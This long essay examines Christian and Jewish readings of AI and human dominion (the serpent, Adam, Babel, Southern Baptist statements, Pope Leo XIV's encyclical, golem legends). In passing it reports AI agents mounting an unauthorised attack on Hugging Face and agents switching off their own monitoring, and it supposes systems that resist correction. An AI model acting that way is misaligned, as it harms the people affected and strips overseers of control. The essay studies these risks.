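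The parallel with AI is closer on knowledge. The serpent knew something true about the tree that the couple could test only by eating. The evangelical theologian Russell Moore (2025) cites the serpent's craftiness as evidence that intelligence never belonged to humans alone. This supports the idea that humans hold their office by appointment, since the serpent outwits the woman and no reader concludes that it should have ruled the garden. But God had already spoken to the couple on the exact point in dispute. A doctor who weighs an AI diagnosis against her own has no such guidance, and if the AI is usually right, she may have a duty to follow it.

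Suppose a water company requires an engineer to approve every change in the chlorine dose. Its AI adviser correctly points out that the engineers have approved all 400 of its recommendations, and the manager drops the requirement. On Kline's reasoning, the manager first went wrong by letting the AI question a rule that kept humans in charge. This reasoning would rule out useful criticism as well as dangerous criticism. On Ansell's reasoning, the manager was free to listen but should have asked what the rule was for. The rule may have been meant to catch a bad recommendation that had not come yet.

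The woman says that the serpent deceived her. The man makes no such claim when he explains why he ate the fruit she gave him, and the New Testament's first letter to Timothy says that only the woman was deceived. Many people who rely on AI for convenience are more like the man. AI can also mislead people without a deceiver, because a chatbot may be wrong.

### AI as Adam

Nick Spencer (2025), in *Rebellious Creation*, instead casts humans as the maker and AI as Adam. Spencer, who works at the British Christian think tank Theos, had heard Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive, warn on the radio that a superintelligent model might depart from its programming and even be malevolent. Spencer thought this sounded like a summary of Genesis, in which a maker creates something good and gives it work to do, but the creature becomes confident in its own intelligence and disobeys. Spencer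 considered such AI unlikely and wrote partly in jest, ending by asking who would volunteer "to go into the matrix this time", as Christians believe God entered the world in Christ.

If AI is the serpent, humans are at fault for deferring to it. Casting AI as Adam instead shifts the fault to AI and makes humans the injured party, in God's place. But humans would not be as blameless as God. Believers can say that God made Adam good, while developers cannot say the same of AI because they do not yet know how to align it reliably.

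Spencer's comparison also fails on the point that matters most for loss of control, because Adam disobeys God without displacing him. God calls Adam out of hiding, questions him, sentences him, and posts guards on the way to the tree of life so that he cannot live for ever. Developers who restrict a misbehaving model do something similar, but the secular warnings concern a system that could stop them from doing so. The comparison also casts humans as God, which is somewhat ironic because the serpent promised humans that they would become like God.

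### How far writers have taken the reading

Few writers in 2025 and 2026 have applied to AI the reading of the Fall as obedience to a lower creature. Those who mention Eden more often compare AI to the fruit. Good Faith Media's *AI and the Ancient Quest to be Like God* likens AI's promise of near-limitless knowledge to the temptation in the garden. Christianity Today's *A.I. in the Garden of Eden* quotes the columnist Peggy Noonan, who was reminded of Adam and Eve by Apple's logo, an apple with a bite taken out. If AI is the fruit, the sin is overreach, and the serpent's rank below humans matters little. In Theopolis Institute's *Becoming What We Make*, a reply to Barlow, Brad Littlejohn argues that to use AI is "to enter into temptation", in the sense of undergoing a test, and worries that people will remodel themselves on the machine. That is a kind of submission to a made thing, but Littlejohn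 draws it from the Psalms' warning about idols.

The blogger pastormiles comes closest in *Tools, Not Taskmasters*, which argues that a tool should serve the person who holds it and that AI inverts dominion when it manages people instead, for example by scoring their behaviour and deciding what they may access. The post describes the serpent's first move as "the redirection of trust" away from God. But it takes the pattern of inversion mainly from Isaiah 14, a taunt that Christian tradition applies to Lucifer, and draws no argument from the serpent's place among the animals. It also denies that AI has a will. The taskmasters are the small group of companies that own the systems, so some humans lose their dominion to other humans. A talking animal is a poor model for that unless someone else is speaking through it, as Kline thinks.

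## Protestant statements on usurping and abdicating dominion

No single authority speaks for all Protestants, so their formal views on AI appear in statements, resolutions and open letters of very different weight. The most explicit one on dominion came from the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its public policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on April 11, 2019.

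### Who usurps in the 2019 Evangelical Statement

Nearly 70 Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders signed the document, according to *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019). Christianity Today (2019) reported that experts in business, technology, public policy, ethics and theology wrote it. Each of its twelve articles contains an affirmation and a denial. *The Work of Our Hands*, a later ERLC guide for churches, includes the full text.

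In the first article, the signatories deny that any technology "should ever be used to usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone. The word "used" implies a user, so the usurper is whoever employs the technology. The third article supports this reading, since there the signatories deny that technology can have moral agency and hold that God will judge only humans, for what they do and for what their tools do. At least one evangelical critic, the AI scientist Joshua Swamidass, shared their low view of AI. In the Wall Street Journal's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), he called the document disappointing, but also called AI "mindless".

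The signatories apply the word "usurp" to advances in AI as well as to people, but only to deny that such advances will usurp God. In the last article, they write that no advance in AI "will usurp him as the Creator of life".

If the usurper in the first article is a person, the victims must be other people, because dominion belongs to humanity as a whole. A state that used AI to manage its citizens against their will would be an example, and in the fifth article the signatories oppose uses of AI that put "human autonomy under the power of the state". The first article is therefore closer to the fear that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else than to the fear that a machine will escape human control.

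The eleventh article states that AI, "even in a highly advanced state, should never be delegated the governing authority" that God gave to humans alone. The wrong here is abdication, although the signatories do not use the word. For the first article they cite Genesis 1, which gives humans authority over other creatures but not over one another. For government they cite Romans 13, in which Paul tells Christians to submit to the governing authorities because God instituted them. Paul assumes that those authorities are human but does not argue that they must be, so a literal-minded reader could even conclude that Christians should obey an AI government once it was in place.

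The signatories expect AI to "far surpass many human abilities", but say they do not fear this, because nothing people create can replace humanity as God's image bearers. On this view, humans hold their office by appointment, so they would keep their standing even if AI did all their work. The seventh article partly addresses the loss of work by saying that humanity should not take AI as a reason to move towards "lives of pure leisure", even if society became rich enough to allow it. Otherwise the signatories ask for little that anyone could enforce, apart from human review of lethal force and a public say in AI policy.

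### What Southern Baptists did next

At a meeting in New Orleans in June 2023, delegates from Southern Baptist churches adopted a resolution on AI. The Pathway (2023), a Missouri Baptist newspaper, reported that it was probably the first statement on the ethics of AI by any denomination. Such resolutions do not bind Southern Baptists, but a former head of the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, writing in The Christian Post (2023), called them a serious indicator of consensus and noted that this one passed overwhelmingly.

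The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* repeats that humans alone bear moral responsibility for AI. The messengers asked leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" it with the utmost care. They also asked users not to deceive people or exploit them to accumulate power. But the text drops the reference to human dominion, and its closing clause states instead that no technology can usurp "the sovereignty and power of God". Believers may find that comforting, but it does not address the 2019 worry about human dominion, since God would still be sovereign over a world that machines ran.

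Messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted eleven resolutions at their June 2026 meeting, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). None of the eleven drafts in the Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about AI. The closest affirmed that digital tools cannot replace "the personal ministry of pastors and members".

The same month, Lifeway, the denomination's publisher, issued the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). Pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist entity had met in April to work on it, with Jason Thacker of the ERLC as principal drafter. It is unsigned but thanks the heads of the denomination's seminaries and agencies for their support. The statement asks ministers to disclose their use of AI, check its output and never let it replace counselling. It calls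 overreliance on AI "an abdication of the responsibility God has bestowed" on church leaders. The word "abdication" thus enters official Southern Baptist writing about AI, but it refers to pastors giving up their office rather than humanity giving up its dominion.

### The letter to President Trump

Two evangelical ministers with ties to Donald Trump addressed the larger danger in an open letter of May 21, 2025. Samuel Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. Johnnie Moore, of the Congress of Christian Leaders, had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Fox News counted 18 signatories at the time, including Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. More than 30 names now appear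 under the version on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation (*Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025).

The signatories favour fast progress on AI for medicine and other practical uses, but oppose building autonomous machines that are more intelligent than people and that "nobody knows how to control". They ask Trump to set up an advisory council, or to give the task to an existing body, and to include people of faith and ethicists. They also insist that America must win the AI race and that they do not want to slow it down. These aims are in tension, because some of the companies in the race are openly trying to build machines that outperform humans at everything. The letter does not propose a way to stop these companies.

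The statement also contains no argument from Genesis. The signatories cite AI researchers and businessmen such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman on the danger. They apply the idea of divine appointment to Trump, who they believe leads the world "by Divine Providence", and add a phrase from the Book of Esther, "such a time as this". They fear loss of control in the secular sense, and they give Trump most of the responsibility for preventing it.

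Other church leaders have since used similar language. Johnnie Moore's organisation endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March text about keeping humans in charge of AI. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, wrote in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". Four denominations that are more liberal, including the Episcopal Church and the United Methodists, chose "Human Agency" as the theme of a joint meeting on AI (UM News, *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI*, 2026).

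### An Adventist prediction of disempowerment

William Jones (2025) predicts in *God, Humanity and AI* that companies' pursuit of AI to replace people, together with "the inevitable ceding of control", will bring about "the disempowerment of humanity". The article first appeared in *Liberty*, a magazine about religious freedom, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church's Trans-European Division republished it as commentary in November 2025.

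The vocabulary and sources are secular. Jones cites a Future of Life Institute article, "Gradual AI Disempowerment", for the claim that people will cede control gradually, and the research organisation RAND for the warning signs that AI might evade oversight. The remedies of licensing, safety standards and legal liability come from a paper by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute.

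Jones uses theology mainly to ask why anyone should mind humans losing control. Jones argues that people who reject the image of God have no clear reason to put humans first, and some technologists accept that humans may be replaced. Jones also fears for religious freedom if very persuasive AI leads believers astray. The article never mentions dominion, although the idea would have helped Jones explain what is wrong with losing control even when the results are good. Jones calls the loss inevitable, yet blames the companies and proposes laws to restrain them. If nobody could prevent the loss, nobody would be to blame, so the prediction makes better sense as a warning of what will happen if the companies carry on.

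Jones does not speak for Adventists as a whole. The church's scholars have focused more on practice, as in the Biblical Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Use in the Church*.

### Delegating a task and abdicating judgment

Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said in a November 2026 interview that people hate AI because they fear losing control. He said that in Genesis, God gave dominion to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents" (The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026)). His remarks are good evidence of what many people believe, but they offer little argument for it. In the same interview, Moore praised Maryland's use of AI to make sure that children got the summer food benefits they were due. His views are consistent only if a government can give AI some of its work without giving up its authority.

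Several of the church documents rely on that distinction. In its guide, the ERLC accepts that an overworked pastor may use AI for many administrative chores, but not as a substitute for preparing a sermon. Christian Daily International's October 2026 opinion piece, *As AI emerges we should not be surprised*, says that people cannot outsource conscience, judgment or accountability before God. But people can stop using their own judgment whenever they like, whereas if God will hold them to account, no contract with a software company can change that. Abdication, then, is giving up judgment while remaining accountable. Leithart's Adam, who had authority over the serpent and declined to use it, is in the same position.

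Suppose an intensive care unit has four free beds and seven patients who need one. The hospital delegates the forecasting to an AI model, which estimates how much a bed would improve each patient's chance of survival. After debate, the hospital published a rule that beds go to the patients they would help most, and that disability never counts against anyone. A doctor applies the rule and can question an estimate that looks wrong.

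Suppose a hospital buys a system that ranks patients itself, and the manufacturer has set it to save as many years of life as possible. Older patients will tend to fall to the bottom, and so will anyone whose disability shortens life. This rule may or may not be fair, but it would conflict with "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" (2019), which rejects "utilitarian applications regarding healthcare distribution" that override human dignity. Even if the rule were perfect, the hospital would have abdicated, because nobody there chose it. A doctor's signature on each ranking would not fix this if the doctor had ten seconds to read it and had never refused one. Most of the blame would belong to the managers who arranged the work that way.

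The hard case is an AI that ranks patients better than the doctors do. If following it saved five more patients in every hundred, more patients would die if doctors insisted on human judgment. The argument that only humans answer to God does not settle this, because a doctor could answer to God for choosing the better system. I think the distinction survives if it separates facts from priorities. Doctors can accept a better forecast without giving up any authority, however good the forecasts become. Deciding whose life should come first is a different kind of question, and a believer who wants people to keep answering it has to say that God gave them the task. The ERLC drew the line in much the same place in 2019. According to an ERLC explainer, people must decide whether a self-driving car should put its passengers' lives first.

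### Whether a thing without a will can usurp

Someone could object that machines cannot usurp anything, because to usurp is to take what one has no right to, and a thing without a will takes nothing. The premises for this objection appear in *Image and Artifact*, a draft confession about AI, which says that a tool "does nothing of itself" and that machines can neither sin nor obey. No church backs the draft. A blogger who appears to be introducing it in *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026) calls the text tentative and asks for corrections.

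The objection does not weaken the first article of the 2019 statement, where the usurper is a person with a tool. Agents that act without permission are harder to fit into this account. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* recounts how a swarm of AI agents made an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026. If nobody used the agents to do this, there was no human usurper, and if the objection is right, there was no machine usurper either. Yet the people who ran the agents had still lost control of them, just as a farmer can lose a field to a river that changes course, even though the river has not stolen it. Showing that a machine has no will, and so is not guilty, therefore does not show that humans are still in charge.

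"Loss of control" is therefore the better description when nobody directed the machine, and "usurpation" is the wrong charge. The people who built and released the machine would be at fault, for abdication or overreach. The British Christians whom Evangelicals Now interviewed also mostly looked for fault in those people. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of human extinction overblown but feared what malicious people could do with powerful agents. Two ministers compared AI with the Tower of Babel, which Pope Leo XIV also uses in his encyclical on AI.

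*Image and Artifact* also denies that people are "the mere subjects of the machines they have made". No event could refute this if it is a confession that God governs history, but it would be false as a description of a patient whose hospital bed depends on a ranking that nobody examines. The draft is more useful on blame, because it makes developers answerable for the consequences they "foresee or ought to foresee". After the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose agents did the same thing could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

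## Babel in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

The Tower of Babel, to which two British ministers compared AI, is also the main image in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Catholic Church, so it has far more authority over Catholics than a Southern Baptist Convention resolution has over Baptists. Leo signed the letter on May 15, 2026, and presented it in Rome ten days later. It has five chapters and is 42,000 words long, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026).

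Leo fears that people will lose their say over their own lives, but he expects them to lose it mostly to other people and to a way of thinking. He hardly discusses an AI that itself governs.

### The builders on the plain of Shinar

Genesis 11:1–9 begins with everyone on earth speaking one language. A group settles on a plain in Shinar, in what is now Iraq, and bakes bricks to build a city and a tower with its top in the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and fear being scattered over the earth. God comes down to look and says that they are one people with one language, and that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them. He confuses their speech so that they cannot understand each other and scatters them, and the building stops. The narrator connects the name Babel, also the Hebrew name for Babylon, with a verb meaning to mix or confuse.

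Readers since at least the second century BC have read the Babel story as one of pride and punishment, which would make it a case of overreach. Theodore Hiebert, an Old Testament scholar at McCormick Theological Seminary in Chicago, argued in 2007 that it is about where the world's cultures came from. PaleoJudaica's *Is the Tower of Babel wobbling?* (2007) quotes his conclusion that "there is no support in the story for viewing God's actions as punishment". The Christian Century reports some of his evidence, including that the verb usually translated "confuse" literally means "mix", as a cook mixes ingredients, and that "disperse" would be a more neutral translation than "scatter". Hiebert thinks the builders were bold but meant no harm.

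Middleton (2012), in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*, agrees with Hiebert that the narrator never accuses the builders of hubris, but disagrees with other parts of his reading. The builders' "let us make" repeats God's own words in Genesis 1:26, so Middleton suggests that they may have been doing a legitimate human task, building as God builds, though he adds that not every attempt to be like God is appropriate. He also thinks the tower was a ziggurat, a stepped tower beside a temple. The Babylonians built ziggurats so that gods could come down, not so that people could climb to heaven, as many interpreters have assumed. This suggests that the builders wanted a god's approval for their city and did not intend to attack heaven.

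The text supports Hiebert on what the narrator leaves out, but God's words are harder to fit into his reading. God remarks on how much the builders will be able to do, then scatters them, as they had feared. Genesis 10 also lists nations with their own languages before the story begins, so Middleton asks whether Babel describes one people's resistance to a diversity that already existed.

Nobody in the Babel story comes under the tower's rule. The golem, a made servant that escapes its maker and that the Chief Rabbinate has invoked at the Vatican, is much closer to AI in that respect. The closest parallel in the Babel tradition is a midrash retold in *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026). The tower had grown so tall that a brick took a year to reach the top. When a worker fell to his death, the others carried on, but when a brick fell, they sat down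 and wept. The builders take no orders from the bricks, yet they have arranged their lives around them instead of around their own needs. Leo's account of who rules whom in the age of AI is similar.

### Babel against Jerusalem

In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo contrasts Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem in the Book of Nehemiah. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court in the fifth century BC, got the king's permission to return to Jerusalem and repair its walls. Leo admires that he "did not impose solutions from above". Nehemiah gave each family a section of wall, listened to their concerns and dealt with opponents. In Babel, Leo sees a power that "claims to dominate the heavens" and a single language that would turn everything into data, including "the mystery of the person".

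The contrast lets Leo avoid simply accepting or rejecting technology, since both groups are building something. Harvard Divinity School (2026) sums up the alternatives as "Babel or care for our earthly home" and adds that the choice is ours. That assumes people can still choose, which they could not if they had already lost control of AI.

Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, who teaches Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, thinks the contrast is too simple. In Chopra-McGowan (2026), *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I*, published in America Magazine, she points out that Nehemiah was also an administrator who managed imperial resources and enforced compliance. In Nehemiah 13 he boasts of attacking Judeans who had married outsiders: "I beat some of them and pulled out their hair." His walls protected people but also shut others out. People who worry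 about a controlling bureaucracy using AI might therefore prefer a different example to follow.

Leo could answer that he is recommending only the way Nehemiah organised the building work, and that a preacher may praise Nehemiah 3 without defending Nehemiah 13. Chopra-McGowan largely grants this, comparing the encyclical to a sermon. But Nehemiah also governed Judah on behalf of a foreign emperor, and the families who had a say in building the wall had no say in who ruled them. A technology company could similarly consult the public about how to use its AI while keeping every important decision for itself.

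Leo reads the Babel story as one about people who forget where their power comes from. Chopra-McGowan's deeper objection is that the danger in Genesis lies in the builders' real power, and God steps in to stop them from gathering too much of it in one place. Pride alone might cause the companies racing to build superhuman AI to fail, but on Chopra-McGowan's reading it would be worse if they succeeded.

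She also reads the single language politically: "A world reduced to one language is not simply unified; it is governable." When all information passes through the same systems, whoever runs them can more easily watch, predict and manipulate people. Leo's remark about a single digital language fits this reading better than it fits a warning against pride. Her reading would also hold if Hiebert were right, because on his account God wanted many cultures and the builders wanted one.

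Jewish interpreters reached a similar view by different reasoning. Polonetsky and Tene explain that the medieval commentator Nachmanides thought the builders reversed God's blessing to spread out and fill the earth. That blessing is in the same verse of Genesis as the command to rule the animals, so by staying in one place the builders were refusing part of the commission that made humans vice-regents. Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, read Babel as a critique of empire. Polonetsky and Tene also cite a Talmudic rule that the ancient high court had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if every judge found the defendant guilty, because the rabbis suspected that judges who all agreed had stopped thinking.

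The rule is useful where officials rely on AI. Suppose a finance ministry, a central bank and three newspapers all ask the same model for advice on a proposed tax, and all agree that the tax is safe. A minister may take this for five opinions when it is one, and a mistake in the model will appear in all five places.

In *A Baptist reading of Pope Leo’s Magnifica Humanitas* (Hatch, 2026), Derek Hatch, a Baptist professor in Kentucky, welcomes Leo's call for shared discernment about AI and says that Baptists have related practices of slow deliberation and listening to dissenting minorities. He is mostly appreciative, and does not address the objections to Leo's use of Genesis and Nehemiah or the competitive disadvantage a company faces if it deliberates slowly.

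### A habit of mind that rules

In paragraphs 92 to 94, Leo takes up the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase his predecessor Francis made prominent in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*. It means the habit of treating everything, including people, as material to measure and control. At the Vatican launch, Anna Rowlands (2026) introduced the new letter as a sequel to *Laudato Si'* and described the paradigm as one "that measures human worth by utility". Hatch lists its values as efficiency, profitability and control. The idea overlaps considerably with Jacques Ellul's account of technique.

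A habit of mind can rule people even when no machine has taken power. Suppose a chain of care homes buys software that scores each shift by how many residents the staff wash and dress in an hour. Nobody tells the staff to stop chatting with residents, but chatting lowers the score, and the score affects their pay. Within a year they chat less. The managers may regret this, but if they drop the score, their costs will rise above those of a competing chain, so even they run the homes according to the score.

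Leo also thinks the public has been too passive. He describes people as "observing from afar and merely hoping for the best", as quoted by Baptist News Global. His remedy in paragraph 97 is that human intelligence must guide technology. He therefore needs a reason why a more capable AI should not be in charge instead.

Part of his reason comes in paragraph 99, where he denies that AI understands. He writes that it feels no joy or pain, does not mature through relationships, and bears no responsibility for what it does. The Vatican had already made similar arguments in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments published under Francis in January 2025. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not count as an artificial form of it, because human intelligence belongs to a living body, grows among other people and seeks the truth. It also holds that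 only humans are moral agents, and it warns that people who treat AI as a greater being would be worshipping humanity, which would become "enslaved to its own work". That phrase is closer than the image of Babel to the idea of humans being displaced by something they made, though it refers to a kind of idolatry and does not forecast an AI government.

Cameron Berg, who founded an organisation that studies AI consciousness, wrote a Wall Street Journal article asking whether the pope will owe AI an apology, according to TaxProf Blog's *Will the Pope Apologize to AI?* (2026). If AI could suffer, Leo's denial would affect how people ought to treat it.

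Leo's denial matters less for the question of who rules, because a machine can have power over people without understanding or a will. It does support the claim that AI would be unfit to hold authority however well it performed, because a vice-regent must answer to someone for how he rules, and on Leo's account AI cannot.

### The people who own AI

The other rulers in the encyclical are the large technology and finance companies, which "exercise de facto power over the conditions of everyday life". Leo criticizes them using subsidiarity, the principle in Catholic social teaching that requires decisions to be made at the most local level that can handle them. Popes used to apply it mainly against overbearing states, but Leo argues that these companies are now the highest level. In paragraph 106 he insists that politics must not abdicate in the face of their power. He therefore faults the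 companies for overreaching and governments for letting them.

Leo makes a similar argument about property. The Church teaches that God gave the goods of the earth to everyone, so private owners must use what they have for the common good. Leo extends this teaching to patents, algorithms, platforms and data. Middleton's reading of Genesis 1 treats rule in roughly the same way, as something that God gave to all people and that a small group has no right to keep.

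In paragraph 107, on alignment, Leo objects that a few people would decide which values AI follows, and he does not think "the moralization of machines" is enough. An alignment researcher might reply that the technical problem comes first, because it hardly matters whose values are chosen until someone knows how to make a powerful system follow any values reliably. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks alignment is unimportant, but it does not remove Leo's worry, because solving the technical problem would make the political one worse. An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would be a far better tool for ruling everyone else than one that sometimes disobeyed them.

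Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the launch and conceded part of Leo's case. He said that every AI company works under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Hatch wonders whether other companies will be as appreciative. Olah's remark also suggests that competition limits what the owners can decide, which complicates the picture of them as rulers. If an executive wants to slow down, investors may not allow it. In that case the owners are subject to the same habit of mind as the care home managers.

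Leo's best-known demand is in paragraph 110. In a passage quoted in WNYC's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity*, he said at the presentation that "Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed," and he added that he had chosen the strong word deliberately. As Hatch explains the demand, people should not entrust AI with lethal force or irreversible actions, and they should free it from the competition, in markets and elsewhere, that pushes companies to build faster and examine the results less closely. A single government could put the first part into law, but the second would need rivals to stop together, since a company or country that disarmed alone would fall behind the others. The evangelical ministers who wrote to President Trump wanted America to win the kind of race that Leo wants to end.

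In the same paragraph, Leo denies that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. He directs this at the owners, and it rules out one argument they might make, that the people who understand AI best should decide what society does with it. A bridge engineer knows best how much weight a bridge will carry, but that does not entitle her to decide which towns get one.

### When no owner is in charge

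Leo's account of power works well as long as someone controls the AI, but it is less clear what he could offer people living under a system that no one controls.

Suppose twelve supermarket chains and haulage firms each use AI agents to buy, price and deliver food. The agents bargain constantly with one another, in far more detail than any employee can follow. One winter a town runs short of flour. The council demands an explanation, and every firm truthfully reports that its own agent followed its instructions. Any firm could switch its agent off, but its shelves would be empty within the week. For practical purposes the agents together decide what the town eats, and no owner could change that alone.

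Leo asks technology companies for transparency, accountability and meaningful participation, but the council in this example gets twelve honest reports and still does not know why there is no flour. Polonetsky and Tene see this danger more clearly than Leo does. They compare people in such a world to ants trying to understand the bond market, and warn that nobody can govern or correct what they cannot understand. They find this warning in the Babel story, when the builders stop understanding each other. In a midrash that Rashi cites, a builder asks for an axe, his partner hands him a shovel, and the builder attacks him.

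A single powerful system that resisted correction would be even harder for Leo's approach to address, because people can disarm only what they still control. The OpenAI agents that switched off their own monitoring showed that a system can start to escape supervision without its owners intending it. If a system did so on a large scale, a pope would be appealing to the consciences of owners who could no longer do anything about it.

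The best reply on Leo's behalf starts from his denial, in paragraph 110, that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. He aimed it at the owners, but nothing in his reasoning restricts it to them. If he is right, an AI that managed food, hospitals and courts better than people do would have no right to govern either. This answers anyone who would welcome rule by AI because it was more competent, and the appointment reading of Genesis gives the same answer. The answer does not reduce the AI's power, but the question of right still has practical effects, because people who believe that a capable system is also a rightful ruler are unlikely to try to take their authority back.

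A defender can add that every AI begins as somebody's project. Before a system could rule without an owner, its owners would have had to build it, connect it to things that matter and stop checking it, and Leo's demands apply to them at each step, while they can still act. The idea of the technocratic paradigm also covers some of the later stages, because the paradigm belongs to nobody in particular and can govern the care homes without any manager wanting the result. The encyclical therefore addresses gradual disempowerment better than a sudden loss of control. It offers readers who expect a sudden loss good reasons for caution, but little about how to recognise the danger or how much time there might be.

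In paragraph 126, Leo insists that humanity is never to be "replaced or surpassed". As a statement about ability, this would be false, since computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades. It could be a statement about worth, but that would not secure human rule, because people could keep all their worth and govern nothing. It makes most sense as an instruction to those who would like to see humanity replaced. Leo has in mind people who want to overcome human weakness by technical means, as well as people who want machines to take over. At the encyclical's launch, Rowlands spoke of a desire "to overcome our humanity, striving to become our own gods". Leo holds that people find fulfilment in freedom, responsibility and care for one another, not in eliminating weakness. A person whose every decision came from a kind and competent machine would be short of responsibility, at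 least.

Leo's demand that AI take no irreversible action may be the most useful part of the letter, if governments apply it to handing authority over to AI. A firm that lets an agent buy its flour can reverse that decision, but probably not after it has closed its buying office and lost its contacts at the mills. Under a strict version of Leo's rule, each of the twelve firms would have to keep enough staff to feed its customers without the agents, and prove it from time to time by switching the agents off for a week. That would be expensive, and a firm that ignored the rule would undercut those that obeyed, so the politicians mentioned in paragraph 106 would have to enforce it.

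## The golem, a made servant that escapes its maker

A golem is a figure of Jewish legend that a learned person shapes from earth and brings to life with Hebrew letters. The most famous golem worked for a rabbi in Prague until it ran wild one Friday evening and stopped only when the rabbi pulled the name of God out of its mouth. But storytellers added the escape late. In *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, published in The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin finds that in the great majority of sources the golem has no practical use and poses no danger.

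### The silent man in the Talmud

The earliest source for the golem is a passage of 23 Aramaic words in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). The word "golem" appears only once in the Hebrew Bible, for the poet's unformed body in Psalm 139, and does not appear in the Talmud passage. In The Posen Library's translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. "You were created by one of our colleagues," Zeira tells the man. "Return to your dust!" In the next lines, two other rabbis study the *Book of Creation* every Friday, use it to make a calf, and eat the calf.

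Zeira does not explain himself, and nobody in the passage criticises Rava. The man's silence does seem to mark a limit, and Rubin suggests that either Rava was not perfectly righteous or the righteous can do less than he claimed. *Three Golems I Have Known* (Dauber 2023) calls the scene a Talmudic Turing test, because Zeira finds out whether the man is human by talking to him. A chatbot would answer Zeira, so it would at least not fail the test the way Rava's man did.

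Zeira turns the man back into dust with a single sentence, although he did not make him. In later versions, a golem is much harder to stop.

### Medieval golems and the standing of their makers

The *Book of Creation*, or Sefer Yetzirah, is a short, cryptic work about the letters with which God made the world. Some medieval Jews treated it as a manual for creating life. Dauber quotes instructions from a thirteenth-century commentary that bears the name of a much earlier scholar, Saadia. The maker buries a figure of virgin earth and walks around it 442 times, reciting alphabets, and it rises alive. If he walks backwards and recites the alphabets in reverse, it sinks into the ground and dies.

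Makers normally unmade their golems. Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, wrote that the medieval golem turned back to dust as soon as it existed, because its purpose was "purely psychic" (Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*). The mystics wanted to come closer to God, and Bilski, in *Jewish Mysticism*, explains that they cared more about the procedure than about what a golem could do for them. The main danger was to the person reciting the letters. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century mystic quoted in Sefaria's *The Golem*, warned that if someone mispronounced the letter for a part of the body, that part of his own body would move out of place.

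One medieval golem turns on its makers, but only by arguing with them. In a text from around 1200, also on Sefaria, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Sira study the *Book of Creation* for three years and make a man. On his forehead are the words "The LORD God is truth". The man uses a knife to scrape away one letter, changing the meaning to "The LORD God is dead". Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks why.

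The man answers with a parable. An architect taught two men all the secrets of his trade. They left him and offered the same services at a lower price, and people stopped honouring the architect and took their commissions to his pupils. The man says that God made humans in his image, but now that his own two makers have made a man as God did, people will say that they are the only gods. Jeremiah asks what to do, and the man tells them to write the alphabets backwards. When they do, he turns to dust. Jeremiah concludes that people should study such things to know God's power but should not practise them.

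The fault here is overreach, and God is the one at risk of displacement. The pupils never attack the architect. He loses his position because they charge less and his customers prefer them. If humans took the architect's place and AI took the pupils', the parable would describe gradual disempowerment quite well. The medieval author had no reason to read it that way, since his golem shows no interest in competing with its makers.

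In *Golems and God*, the historian Moshe Idel finds two attitudes in the sources. Some writers thought a person who made a golem was imitating God and so testifying to the creator's greatness. Others feared a "potential usurpation" of God's status as the only maker of humans. Idel thinks this fear entered Judaism in the early Middle Ages, apparently through a source in Arabic, and that some Jewish mystics rejected it. His example of real rivalry is Simon Magus, a magician in early Christian writings, who boasts that he made a boy out of air and that this was a nobler work than God's, since God had the easier task of starting with earth. Simon credits his own power, whereas most of the later Jewish mystics credited the letters.

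According to the publisher's summary of Idel's *Golem*, the idea of the golem gave the Jewish elite an exceptional status, because only a profound knowledge of Hebrew could bring such a creature to life. In Idel's account, making a golem brought the scholar nearer to God without threatening God's place. Idel adds in the introduction that medieval masters could aim so high because they felt close to God, while modern people, who do not, are afraid of their own creative powers.

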